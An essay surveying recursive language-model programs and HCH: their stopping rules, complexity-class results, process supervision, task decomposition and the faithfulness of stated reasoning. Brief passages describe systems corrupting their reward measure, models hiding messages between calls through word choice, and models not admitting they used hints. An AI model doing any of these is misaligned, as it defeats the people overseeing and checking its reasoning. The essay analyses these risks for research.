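The program can also stop splitting at random. If it forces a random third of the calls that would have split their question to answer directly, $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and every run ends, after an average of five calls. The number of calls still has no fixed maximum, and the forced answers can occur anywhere in the tree instead of only at the bottom.

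### How current systems stop

An RLM's loop ends only when the model marks an answer as final. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) criticizes this stopping rule because it doesn't come from the structure of the problem. Zhang and colleagues cap the recursion depth at one by default.

Such a limit doesn't cap the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues note that the context roughly limits the number of rounds, since each round adds text to it. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's context of 272,000 has room for 136 rounds. But each round can launch any number of calls from inside a loop, so they write that one would typically want to limit the rounds as well. The code can also loop forever without calling a model, and only a time limit would stop that.

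In practice, the failures look more like wasted work than endless recursion. In one of Wang's runs at depth 2, DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds working out whether one category of question was more common than another. It launched new calls to check answers it already had and produced only 11,715 tokens. Wang attributes this to the lack of a stopping mechanism in the REPL and calls for a better one.

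Even a single call can fail to stop on its own. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports a test that asked a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to write an arithmetic expression as a nested structure. The model kept opening new levels until it hit a cap on the depth or the limit of 400 tokens. These levels were nested brackets in one output, but a program that turned each level into a call would have had the same problem.

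A cap on the total number of calls limits computation directly, but the order of the calls then matters. At $p = 0.6$, a program that finishes one branch before starting the next has a one-in-three chance that its first branch never ends, which would use up the whole budget and leave no calls for the second subquestion. Dividing the budget among the helpers at each level seems better. A call with a budget of 100 could count one for itself and give 49 to each of two helpers, who could give 24 to each of theirs, so the tree could never be more than six levels deep. The budget shrinks with every call, so this satisfies Kennaway's condition even for questions that have no natural size.

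## How much more can deep recursion compute than a fixed chain?

A depth limit or a budget ensures that a program returns, but it also limits the problems the program can solve. Complexity theory classifies problems, usually ones with a yes-or-no answer, by how much time or memory they need as the input gets longer. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^3$. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, meaning within $2^{p(n)}$ steps for some polynomial $p$.

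Each class includes the one before it. An algorithm can't use more memory than it has time to write to, and an algorithm with polynomial memory must finish within exponentially many steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and loop forever. Theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P. Most expect PSPACE to differ from both, but nobody has proved it.

### Simulating a computer with copies of Hugh

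Hubinger (2020) asked in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* which of these classes HCH can reach. He took the approach from *AI safety via debate*, in which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge.

Hubinger replaces Hugh with an algorithm $H$ that can solve any problem in P but nothing harder. $H$ can also ask the model $M$ questions, and the time $M$ takes to answer doesn't count toward $H$'s running time. A training method *accesses* a class if, for every problem in that class, $H$ has a strategy that makes every model with the lowest possible training loss answer every input correctly. In imitative amplification, the loss on a question $q$ is the negative logarithm of the probability $M$ gives to $H$'s answer. The loss is lowest when $M(q) = H(q, M)$ for every question, which is the HCH equation.

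He first showed that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. The table uses the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to determine what to write, whether to move left, right or stay put, and which state comes next. In the proof, a copy of $H$ receives the whole tape in its question, carries out one step, and passes the new tape to another copy. The copy that sees the machine stop reports the result, and the others pass it back up.

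This is a chain, since each copy has only one helper. It works as long as a polynomial-time $H$ can read the whole tape, so it can solve every problem in PSPACE. A computation that takes exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, which no copy could read in full.

A commenter under Hubinger's post sketched a way around this, in which no copy ever reads the tape. Hubinger replied that he already had a similar proof, and he published it on 22 July 2020. The copies ask about single cells at single moments. In simplified form, a copy that has to report the machine's state at step $i$ does the following:

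```
machine_at(i):
    if i = 0:
        return the starting state and the first symbol
    state, symbol = ask for machine_at(i - 1)
    left  = ask for the symbol left of the head at step i - 1
    right = ask for the symbol right of the head at step i - 1
    look up the rule for (state, symbol)
    return the new state and the symbol now under the head
```

A second kind of question is about the symbol $j$ cells away from the head at step $i$. The copy that gets it asks for the state and symbol at step $i-1$ and works out how the head moved. If the head was on that cell at step $i-1$, the copy works out what the machine wrote there. Otherwise, it asks what the cell contained at step $i-1$.

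Suppose the machine checks whether a row of digits contains an even number of ones. It starts at the left end in the state "even", moves one cell to the right at each step, and switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. Given the digits 101, a copy asked about step 3 learns that at step 2 the state was "odd", the head was on a 1, and the next cell was blank. It looks up the rule and answers "even, on a blank cell". The copy doesn't need to know what the machine is for or what the other digits were.

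Each copy does very little, even if the machine runs for a very long time. The questions also stay short, because even a very large step number has few digits. For example, $10^{30}$ has only 31. In general, an exponentially large step number has polynomially many digits, so $H$ can read it. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP. In strong HCH, pointers let a copy work on a tape of any length, and Hubinger shows that the tree can then solve any problem that an algorithm can solve.

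The proof limits what each copy reads and does, but not the number of copies, which can be enormous. In the strategy above, a copy asked about the machine's state needs up to three helpers, and a copy asked about a cell needs up to two. Finding the state after ten steps can take 13,859 copies, although they ask at most 121 different questions. Each further step multiplies the number of copies by about 2.4, so 300 steps could take about $10^{115}$ copies, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer would finish 300 steps in well under a millionth of a second.

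### The objection from physical machines

These results are lower bounds on what HCH can solve, and a cleverer strategy might solve more. They also apply only to optimal models. Hubinger points out that even if a method can solve the problems in a class, a person may not be able to check the answers. If one allows only answers that a polynomial-time judge can verify, debate drops from PSPACE to NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check.

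One commenter under the post argued that if P differs from PSPACE, nobody can build an optimal model trained by one of these methods, because it would solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do for large inputs. The safety arguments for these methods are about optimal models, so they don't establish that any real model is safe. The commenter also noticed that the proofs assume $H$ gets quick answers from $M$, which no physical $M$ could always provide.

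Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't automatically apply to real models. He didn't think this necessarily counted against the methods, since one could look for guarantees that also hold away from the optimum.

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, replied that the classes are analogies. In the analogy, P stands for what a person can do unaided, so the first premise becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The newsletter also pointed out that the literal classes don't fit people well. Its writer can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, although the general problem is NP-complete (among the hardest in NP). But he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

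On this reading, the proofs matter because they show how a weak judge can become a strong system. The same writer therefore found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original proof for debate, in which the two sides narrow down their disagreement much as real debaters might. He didn't expect HCH to work in practice by simulating Turing machines.

His last point seems to me the most serious, and it relates to a gap in the definition of "accesses". The definition requires only that a suitable strategy exists for $H$, and the strategies in the proofs all start from a machine that solves the problem. Another commenter gave the extreme example of an algorithm that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It runs in constant time, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know the proof. Similarly, a town that wants to know whether to replace its bridge has no machine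 for Hugh's copies to simulate.

### Recursive models

Six years later, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, which Yang, Srebro and Li presented at ICML 2026, gave a similar analysis of language models. Their recursive model is a single language model that can also call itself and return an answer. It uses four special tokens to mark the start and end of each call and each return.

A call works like opening a subproblem in the arithmetic experiments by Yang and colleagues. The current context pauses, the same model works on the question in a fresh context, and only the answer comes back. In the basic version, the paused context keeps the answer and the text before the call, but not the question.

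At any moment there is a stack of contexts, and only the top one is active. Yang, Srebro and Li measure *local space*, the length of the longest context, and *global space*, the total length of all the contexts on the stack. Local space matters more in practice because the model has to read the active context for every token it writes, while the program can store the paused contexts elsewhere.

Let $S$ be the limit on local space, which must be at least the input length. $\mathsf{TIME}(f)$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}(f)$ are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve within $f$ steps and $f$ cells of tape, respectively, up to a constant factor. The table shows how the solvable problems depend on recursion depth.

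| Depth of recursion | Problems solvable with local space of order $S$ | If $S$ is polynomial in the input length |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | At least $\mathsf{TIME}(S)$, at most about $\mathsf{TIME}(S^2)$ | P |
| Constant | $\mathsf{SPACE}(S)$ | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | $\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S)})$ | EXP |

In ordinary chain of thought, the model makes no calls and everything it writes stays in its context, so a context of $S$ tokens allows at most $S$ tokens of work.

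Two levels of recursion are enough to reach $\mathsf{SPACE}(S)$. The inner context simulates a machine step by step until it is nearly full, then writes a summary of the machine's tape. The outer context only opens a fresh inner context with that summary. This can continue for exponentially many steps, as long as the summary always fits. This construction is close to Hubinger's PSPACE proof, in which each copy passes the whole tape to the next, except that the old context closes before the new one opens. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that no method that keeps its work in a single context can go beyond $\mathsf{SPACE}(S)$, so they argue that shallow recursion has no advantage over summarizing.

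With unlimited depth, no single context needs to hold the whole tape. The proof defines five functions that call one another. Three give the machine's state, its head position, and the contents of a given cell at step $t$. Each computes its answer from results for step $t-1$ and the machine's rule. A fourth uses the head position and cell contents to find the symbol under the head, and a fifth goes through the steps until the machine stops.

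This is the same decomposition as in Hubinger's EXP proof. The main difference is that his copies locate a cell by its distance from the head, whereas these functions use its position on the tape. Yang, Srebro and Li do not cite his post. Both arguments are close to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 theorem that exponential time is equivalent to polynomial space on a machine that can branch and combine the results of its branches with "and" and "or". Yang, Srebro and Li give a second proof that uses this theorem directly.

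They also prove that a transformer of constant size can carry out the small step in each context, whereas HCH assumes that the component at each node can do its job. The proof is for an idealized transformer whose attention picks out exactly the highest-scoring positions. The construction writes the rules of the simulated machine into the weights, so every problem needs its own transformer and, as in HCH, someone has to know an algorithm first.

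The running time is also similar. Without caching, the number of calls can grow fourfold with each simulated step, so a computation of exponential length can take doubly exponential time. Storing answers for reuse would reduce this to exponential time, but the basic recursive model has nowhere to store them. Recursion also doesn't help a model read a long input, because the theorems assume that every context has room for the whole input.

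### Richer controllers and the depth that is needed

The recursive model follows one fixed rule for calls and returns, while real systems have more complex code around the model. Yang, Srebro and Li therefore also define *recursive agentic systems*, in which a controller can send text to several models and tools, edit the replies, and start a new run of itself or of another controller. In one of their examples, a prover writes proofs and a verifier checks them. If a proof is incomplete, the verifier sends the missing parts back to the prover.

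They prove that such systems can't solve more problems than the simple recursive model with the same local space and the same kind of depth limit, provided the tools don't add computing power. So the whole gain comes from the model's ability to call itself, and a more elaborate controller adds nothing asymptotically. It might still make a big difference to speed, cost or accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

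This upper bound complements Hubinger's results on HCH, which are only lower bounds. If Hugh is a polynomial-time algorithm and the length of every question in the tree is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the original question, then weak HCH is a recursive agentic system, and the least solution of its equation can't decide any problem outside EXP. Together, the two results would put weak HCH at exactly EXP under these assumptions.

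Recursion must be more than polynomially deep to solve problems outside PSPACE. For constant depth, Yang, Srebro and Li prove the PSPACE upper bound by storing one context per level and working through the tree one branch at a time. The same method works for any polynomial depth, because polynomially many contexts of polynomial length still fit in polynomial memory. Recursive language models with a depth limit of 1, 2 or 3, like those of Zhang and colleagues, are far shallower than this, so the theorem gives no reason to expect depth 3 to beat depth 1.

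### Satisfiability puzzles

Yang, Srebro and Li tested recursion on satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables meets a set of conditions. They used an existing benchmark that turns such problems into short stories. In one, Alice and Carol must either both join a research project or both stay out, at least one of them must join, and they can't both join. The top call first tries having Alice join. Carol then has to join too, which breaks the last condition, so the answer comes back as "No". The top call next tries having Alice stay out, but then Carol has to stay out too and nobody joins, so the puzzle has no solution.

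They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on records of a standard search algorithm solving such puzzles. The training set included easy puzzles (4 to 19 conditions) and medium ones (20 to 30), all with at most 15 variables, but no hard ones (31 to 50). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 50%. The other models' scores come from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

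| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-Distill, 14 billion parameters | 84.3 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |

The other models answered from a prompt alone, without training on these puzzles. The comparison therefore shows that a small model trained on a good search procedure can beat much larger models without such training. It can't show how much of the gain is due to recursion, because no copy of Qwen2.5 was trained on the same searches written out in a single context. The larger models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't show how today's models would do.

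A score of 64% on the hard puzzles is better than guessing, but a solver that worked out only 28% of them and tossed a coin for the rest would do equally well. With 100 puzzles at each level, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. The algorithm that produced the training records solves all of these puzzles without a language model, so the experiment tests how well the model imitates a search, not whether the search is useful.

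The theory also doesn't predict a gain from deep recursion on satisfiability. Satisfiability is in NP, and therefore in PSPACE, so a model that summarizes its notes could in principle solve it with the same amount of context. For example, it could try every possible assignment in turn and write down only the current one.

### Go on a 4×4 board

The second experiment makes a fairer comparison. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a small model with about 3.2 million parameters from scratch to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. Proving that a position is a win requires finding one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, while proving that it is a loss requires showing that every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position. The model learned to reproduce proofs written by an exact solver.

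The experiment compared three versions of the model, all trained on the same proofs. The chain-of-thought version had the entire proof so far in its context. PENCIL also worked in one context, but it replaced each finished part of the proof with its result. The recursive version examined each position in a separate context. Trace accuracy is the percentage of test positions for which the model predicted every token of the proof correctly. In the harder test, each version trained on the shortest proofs and then had to reproduce the longest ones.

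| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace accuracy, same kind of positions as in training | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Trace accuracy, longer proofs than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct final answer | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct final answer with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The versions had the same size, data and number of training steps, so the differences in their results come from what each could read. The recursive version did best on every measure, and its longest context was about 1/300 as long as chain of thought's.

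The trace accuracy figures come from a test that supplied the correct text before each token, so an early mistake couldn't mislead the model later. Without this help, which Yang, Srebro and Li tested only on positions like those in training, all three versions usually got the final answer right. Chain of thought got 96.9% of the answers right but gave a valid proof for only 81.6%, which suggests that it sometimes found the answer by a shortcut.

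Yang, Srebro and Li chose Go because it is EXPTIME-complete on arbitrarily large boards, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in EXP. But the 4×4 board in their experiment has a limited number of positions, so a fixed table could solve it. The experiment therefore tests whether short contexts help a model learn, not whether recursion solves problems that are out of reach without it.

Yang and colleagues' later experiments on arithmetic expressions test depth more directly. They trained models on runs with up to ten nested levels and tested them on deeper ones. The recursive version stayed accurate, while the version that read the full text became steadily less accurate as depth increased.

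### What a short chain gives up

A program with a fixed number of calls can write only a fixed multiple of its context length. Ten calls of 100,000 tokens each can produce at most a million tokens. This is enough for many questions, but a satisfiability problem with 50 variables has about $10^{15}$ possible assignments, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. A loop that carries a short note from call to call could try them all, given enough time. So fixing the number of calls greatly limits what a program can compute, even if it never needs to recurse.

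Some problems are beyond any fixed chain. A fixed chain of calls to a fixed model with a polynomial context runs in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem, because EXP is larger than P. Playing perfect Go on boards of every size is one such problem, so a fixed chain can't do it, though unlimited recursion can in principle.

A chain can get around this limit by calling a tool. If the model writes a solver in Python and the program runs it, two calls are enough to start a computation of any length. The theorems cover problems that a Turing machine can solve, which ordinary code can also solve. Recursive calls to a language model seem more useful when nobody can write the code, as with the question about the bridge. The theorems don't show how much recursion helps there, because they apply only when there is an algorithm to simulate.

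The theorems also need every call to be right. Their models are functions that always give the same output for the same context, with weights chosen so that the output is always correct. In the Go experiment, the longer proofs took an average of about 316 contexts. If the model had an equal and independent chance of getting each context right, a trace accuracy of 38.5% would correspond to about 99.7% per context. At that rate, the chance of getting 10,000 contexts in a row right would be about one in ten trillion, and an exponentially long computation can take far more calls than that.

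Voting would deal with independent mistakes, and the number of repeats per question would have to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. It wouldn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time. Lowering the temperature to make the model behave like a function would cause it to repeat all its mistakes in this way.

Training is another obstacle, because the theorems show only that suitable weights exist. The full-text models that Yang and colleagues trained learned shortcuts, even though they could have imitated the recursive models. A general-purpose language model is even less likely to have learned the procedure in the proofs, since nobody trained it to simulate a Turing machine one cell at a time.

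Tests on prompted models mostly show simpler failures. Wang describes one of his two tasks as equally difficult for any length of text, and the other as growing in difficulty in proportion to the length. Neither needs anything close to exponential work, so the theorems don't predict any gain from a second level of recursion, and he found none. In one run at depth 1, Kimi K2 worked out that the answer was 5 but returned a line of Python that would have printed it, instead of the number itself. The run took more than 20 minutes and scored zero.

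## Can a program be trusted because its steps can be read?

Someone who asks a program whether the town should replace its bridge can't check the answer against a known one, so they need another reason to trust it. In HCH, that reason is the character of the person at each node. If Hugh is prudent and well-meaning, then a prudent and well-meaning person did every step, though critics doubt that this is enough. A language model cascade has no such person, but its separate calls exchange only strings, which people can read.

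### What passing only strings guarantees

Take one call in a cascade. Let $s$ be its prompt, which contains every string the program passes to it. Let $h$ be everything that went on inside earlier calls, such as the model's internal activations and the words it almost chose. The probability that the call outputs $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid s, h) = p(y \mid s).$$

Given $s$, $h$ makes no difference. This follows from the graph of the program, where every arrow into a call comes from a string, so it holds for any model and any kind of training. A chain of thought within a single call lacks this separation, because the model can use its internal processing of the whole question while writing each word. It may therefore compute its answer early and then write steps that played no part in producing it.

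Suppose a program asks whether 391 is prime and one call gets the prompt "Does 17 divide 391?" An earlier call's guess that 391 is prime can't influence that call. If it wrongly outputs "no", the cause is the weights, the random draw or the prompt. A person can correct the reply and rerun the later calls, and the old reply won't affect them.

The guarantee requires $s$ to include everything the call can reach. In REPL-Plan, where a child session keeps its history, $s$ is the whole history. Strings can also be too long to read. The recursive language model that answered the beauty pageant question had 8.3 million tokens in a variable. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 400 hours to read them, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

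Even a short string may not contain the reasons that produced it. The reply about 17 might include a worked division that had no effect on the "no", and a reader couldn't tell, because the inside of a call is still hard to inspect. Wording can carry information too. If a model can phrase a sentence in two equally natural ways, its choice can convey one bit, and twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages. Another call to the same model might respond to the pattern while a human reader saw only ordinary prose, and the independence property doesn't rule this out.

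The final call's prompt usually includes the original question. In the question-thought-answer program, the answer comes from $p(A \mid T, Q)$, so the model can work it out from $Q$ and ignore the thought $T$. If it does, a reader can't learn from $T$ how the model got the answer, even if $T$ is convincing.

A cascade can also reach a bad conclusion even when each step is correct. Suppose it recommends closing a bridge after correctly finding that repairs would cost more than a ferry and that a ferry could carry the daily traffic, but no step covers how ambulances would cross at night. Checking the steps one at a time wouldn't reveal the omission, because every finding in the trace is true.

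Combining correct answers is a separate skill from producing them. In a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, cited by Reppert and colleagues, models got the full question wrong about 40% of the time even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. Chain of thought narrowed this gap, and having the model ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed it further.

### Supervising the process

Ought wanted people to understand the role of each step, not just be able to read its text. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Supervising outcomes means adjusting a system according to how good its final results are, while supervising the process means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Archaeologists can't check their dates for the first stone tools against a known answer, so they trust them because of the process, which includes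 giving reasons for the age of the sediment the tools lay in.

Splitting a system into parts doesn't by itself make its steps readable. MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a part that predicts the next "state" of the game from the current one and a move. But training adjusted all the parts together to earn more reward, so these states needn't correspond to anything a person would recognize.

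If a developer trains all of a cascade's calls together on the final score, a subanswer may drift towards whatever wording raises the score. The calls would still exchange only strings, and the independence property would still hold, but the strings would no longer mean what they appear to mean.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's first argument is about usefulness. Outcome data is plentiful for some tasks, such as keeping people watching videos, and scarce for others, such as predicting the effects of a policy over thirty years. Training on outcomes will therefore improve AI fastest at the first kind of task. If people could break a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, they could supply demonstrations and feedback for each step.

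The second argument is about safety. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do what people want. A system made of parts that each do a job people understand, for reasons they understand, has no overall score to corrupt. This is called "safety by construction", although it depends on people understanding the parts or being able to trust whatever built them.

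They acknowledged the pressure to train systems end to end, which almost always improves performance on any one metric. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones. They imagined an advanced process-based system that would reject changes that made its parts less meaningful, but admitted that it would be much less stable than an end-to-end system. Reppert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that process supervision was ahead only because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They expected outcome-based training to overtake it unless the tools for process supervision improved.

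That forecast looks partly right. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) write in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* that the usual training of today's reasoning models rewards only correct answers and the right output format. But process supervision has survived as a training method. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on each step of a math problem made the steps correct more often but required more labelling. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on steps was much more reliable, but leaves open whether this extends beyond mathematics, where a step is usually plainly right or wrong. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, the idea has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", since January 2025.

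### Do hard problems split?

Ought's whole case depends on long tasks breaking into parts that make sense separately. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked this assumption in a 2022 post that he labelled as deliberately one-sided. He compared HCH to a bureaucracy with unlimited staff. In his experience, real bureaucracies perform badly even though most people in them are decent and try to help, because so much is lost when one person hands a problem to another.

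Wentworth's most direct evidence was an experiment by Ought in which a group of people took turns on a programming puzzle from the website Project Euler. Each person worked on it for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it on. (Wentworth remembered turns of about five minutes, but another researcher mentioned ten in a comment from the time.) A participant told him that people spent most of their turn catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. Another participant compared taking a turn to returning to one's own abandoned problem without having written down what to do next.

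Wentworth also gave an example from business. A shop owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected a shop owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two of them together. An engineer in the comments described, from experience, solutions that nobody who knew only the laser or only the chip would have found. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared once someone realized that the customer needed something slightly different.

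Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But he argues that an alignment strategy built on splitting problems needs nearly every subproblem to split, and that a single one that doesn't could ruin the result.

The most detailed reply came from Rohin Shah, who had predicted that the relay would go badly, including that a later participant might solve the puzzle alone. He was nevertheless more hopeful about versions built from AI systems. A model trained only to do the task wouldn't have employees' other aims. One model would fill every position, so developers could work out an elaborate protocol once instead of teaching it to each new employee. The scale would also be much larger, since after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per node, the model would approximate a tree of about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, nodes.

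Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but thought people should then prioritize testing such protocols on humans. The numbers did not persuade him, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether the comparison with companies works. Economists explain why organizations are inefficient by assuming that the people in them want different things, which copies of one person don't. Wentworth replied that even people with the same goals struggle to work out which contributions were valuable. Someone else supported Wentworth with a story from the pandemic about housemates who trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk. They saved most of this effort by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, because a price conveyed what long discussions had not. Dai answered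 that slow, detailed discussion is no great problem for a tree with unlimited free labour, although he was sceptical of HCH for other reasons.

Dai's argument supports HCH much more strongly than it supports a cascade, where every call costs money. Shah's point about protocols does apply to cascades, because a developer can test a prompt once and use it in every node. The relay is weak evidence against either HCH or cascades, since its players had very little time and no agreed method. Shah said he would have been considerably more optimistic with thirty minutes per person.

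A program that splits a problem across calls can miss solutions that appear only when all the facts are considered together. Long contexts help because the program can keep more of the facts in one prompt. A call that can read 100,000 tokens takes in about as much as a person reads in five hours. But as each call does more of the reasoning, less of it passes between calls, where a person can inspect it.

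Defenders of HCH gave house-hunting as an example of a task that can be split. A buyer could have copies of himself each judge one feature of one neighbourhood, such as its safety or prices, and have other copies compare the results. This works because the buyer already knows which features matter. Language models can also manage splits of this kind. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that most of 120 manually checked decompositions by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model were usable, and that weaker models were less dependable. However, the test questions each needed several facts in a row, so the way to split them was already built in.

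Wentworth's other worry, memetic selection (catchy arguments spreading up the tree), applies to a person reading the steps. A message that reaches the top of a huge tree has convinced many copies along the way, whether or not it is true, so it could also convince the person inspecting the trace.

### Does splitting make the stated reasoning more faithful?

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers test it by changing something and checking whether the answer also changes.

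*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting a model from the same family as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model wrote subquestions and answered them within one context. In the third, factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a fresh context that didn't include the original question, then used the subanswers to answer the original question in a final call. The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

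In one test, the model inserted a mistake into a step of the reasoning and rewrote the later steps, and the researchers checked whether the final answer changed. In another, they added a remark from the user to the question, suggesting a wrong answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
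| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions accounted for most of the change in the second row. In the last row, only the separate contexts helped, as the independence property would predict, since a call that never receives the user's suggestion can't follow it. The remaining loss of 9.2 points may come from the calls that write the subquestions and the final answer, which still received the suggestion.

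Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked the same unanswerable subquestion again. This is a small version of the problem Wentworth described.

The planted-mistake test is harder to interpret. If the model notices the mistake and corrects it in a later step, its answer stays the same, just as it would if the model had ignored the reasoning. Chain of thought's low score may therefore partly reflect better recovery from errors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model and acknowledge that they had no way to know its true reasoning.

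*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) removed some of this ambiguity by using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate step into the answer. In one, the model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and then gives a score. Suppose it ticks items worth two and three points and gives a score of five. If the researchers also tick a third item worth three points, the score should become eight. If the model still gives five, it isn't using the checklist to work out the score.

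They ran 12 open models on four such tasks and recorded how often the answer matched the model's own intermediate step, and how often it matched both before and after the edit. The table shows the smallest and largest Qwen3 models on two of the tasks. In the second task, the model traces the variables in a short program and then predicts its output.

| Task | Model size, in parameters | Matched before the edit | Matched before and after |
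|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 1.7 billion | 44% | 17% |
| Marking chemistry answers | 235 billion | 83% | 70% |
| Predicting a program's output | 1.7 billion | 26% | 13% |
| Predicting a program's output | 235 billion | 74% | 16% |

The large model followed an edited checklist fairly well but almost always disregarded an edited trace. Somov and colleagues suggest that the model could work out the program's output directly from the code, whereas a score depends on adding up the checklist. So a stronger model may rely less on its written steps whenever it doesn't need them.

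The large model gives the program's real output when it ignores the false edit to the trace, but it doesn't seem to be simply resisting errors. If models were doing that, they would accept true corrections more readily than false edits, yet across most models and tasks they accepted false edits more readily. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the corrections applied only to cases the model had got wrong, which were probably harder.

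Most of the problem disappeared when the model passed its checklist or query to a tool that computed the answer. Training the model to follow edited steps also helped a good deal, but stronger instructions helped only a little. These results favour ending a cascade with ordinary code where a rule can determine the answer, or leaving the original question out of the final prompt, as selection-inference does in its inference step.

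Senatorov and colleagues went further and trained models to write the whole solution as a graph of operations, which a program then executes, so the graph determines the answer. Four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters averaged 35% on school math problems with redefined arithmetic operators, compared with 24% for the same models trained on ordinary worked solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they averaged 19%, while models rewarded for final answers in free text reached 61%. The 61% may be inflated because the models had probably seen some of the MATH problems before, but many of these problems also don't reduce to a list of simple operations.

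In a separate experiment, the models also wrote their own answer after the graph, and it tended to follow from the graph. But training had rewarded them for making the two agree, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. A model could also find the answer first and then write a graph that produces it.

The reasoning within a single call is even less dependable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the rate at which reasoning models admitted using a hint was often below 20%. *RFEval* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning used to train such models can make their reasoning less faithful, because the reward depends on the final answer even when the reasoning is incoherent. A program can keep a misleading hint out of a call's prompt, but if one gets in, a person reading the output will probably not learn that it influenced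 the answer.
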